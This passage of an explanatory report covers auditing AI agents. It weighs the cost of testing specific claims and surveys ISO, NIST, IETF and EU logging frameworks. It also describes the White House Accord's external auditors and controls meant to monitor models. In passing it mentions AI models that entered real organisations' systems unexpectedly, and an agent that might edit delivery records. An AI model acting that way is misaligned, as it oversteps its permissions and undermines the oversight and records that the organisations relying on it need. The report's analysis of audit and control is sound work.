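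Specific claims require more testing because customers can share fewer of the tests. If each of a vendor's 2,000 customers ran 299 tests to rule out a 1% failure rate, they would run 598,000 tests in total and need to repeat them after a major change. Customers with the same prompt, tools and kinds of invoice could pool some of this work. Companies can also choose claims that are easy to meet. Zhao's rewritten claim, for example, leaves out emails without attachments, although their text can disclose secrets. Some policies, such as a rule against disclosing identifying information, are hard to test this way because the auditor has to interpret what each message reveals.

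Specific claims are worth the expense for the invoice company's payments because the bank already keeps an independent record and errors have a dollar value. Added criteria are more useful for the vendor and the laboratory, whose systems the company can't test itself. The auditor still has to follow the existing rules when combining the two, because neither a certificate nor a well-written claim is enough to establish whether the accounts are materially wrong.

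### Official frameworks

Official work on AI has so far mostly added criteria or guidance. ISO 42001 remains the standard for certifying a company's AI management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates, including their auditors' competence. It should make the certificates more reliable, but it does not extend them to an agent's decisions.

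In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed control overlays for AI, including overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Each overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use. An overlay can help the invoice company choose its controls, but an auditor still has to test them. A separate NIST draft from July 2026 provides templates for documenting AI. According to Zhao, the draft covers only datasets and models and leaves entire systems to future work, so it has no set place to document the approval step or the rules that determine whether an agent's action takes effect.

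The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is drafting a framework for agents' identities and permissions. The draft says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", which supports Zhao's second condition. But its minimum list of audit fields doesn't include an action's arguments. A log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent requested a payment but not the amount or the account.

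The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Zhao points out that even where the duty applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026.

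US bank regulators revised their model risk guidance in 2026, and the new version appears to exclude generative and agentic AI. If so, a bank can't treat compliance with that guidance as evidence that anyone has validated its payment agent. The bank would still have to manage the agent's risks under its general duties.

### Audits under the White House Accord

The laboratories themselves will soon have outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for implementing it. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce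 a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement describing the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls should prevent incidents like those in which Anthropic's models entered real organisations' systems.

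Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards, which the companies will set internally, are due a month after the auditors, so an auditor hired in December may have to wait for criteria. Desai criticises the Accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. These omissions are real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

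"Model safety" has no policy version, period, records or decision rule, so it is not yet an auditable claim. Preventing unexpected access is easier to turn into one. A laboratory could claim that none of its models connected to an outside system without permission during tests in the first quarter of 2027, and name the network provider's traffic records as the independent evidence. If an auditor confirmed that claim, the invoice company could file the result with the laboratory's SOC 2 report. The company would still need to stop its own agent from editing delivery records, because edits made with a permission the company granted are not unexpected access.
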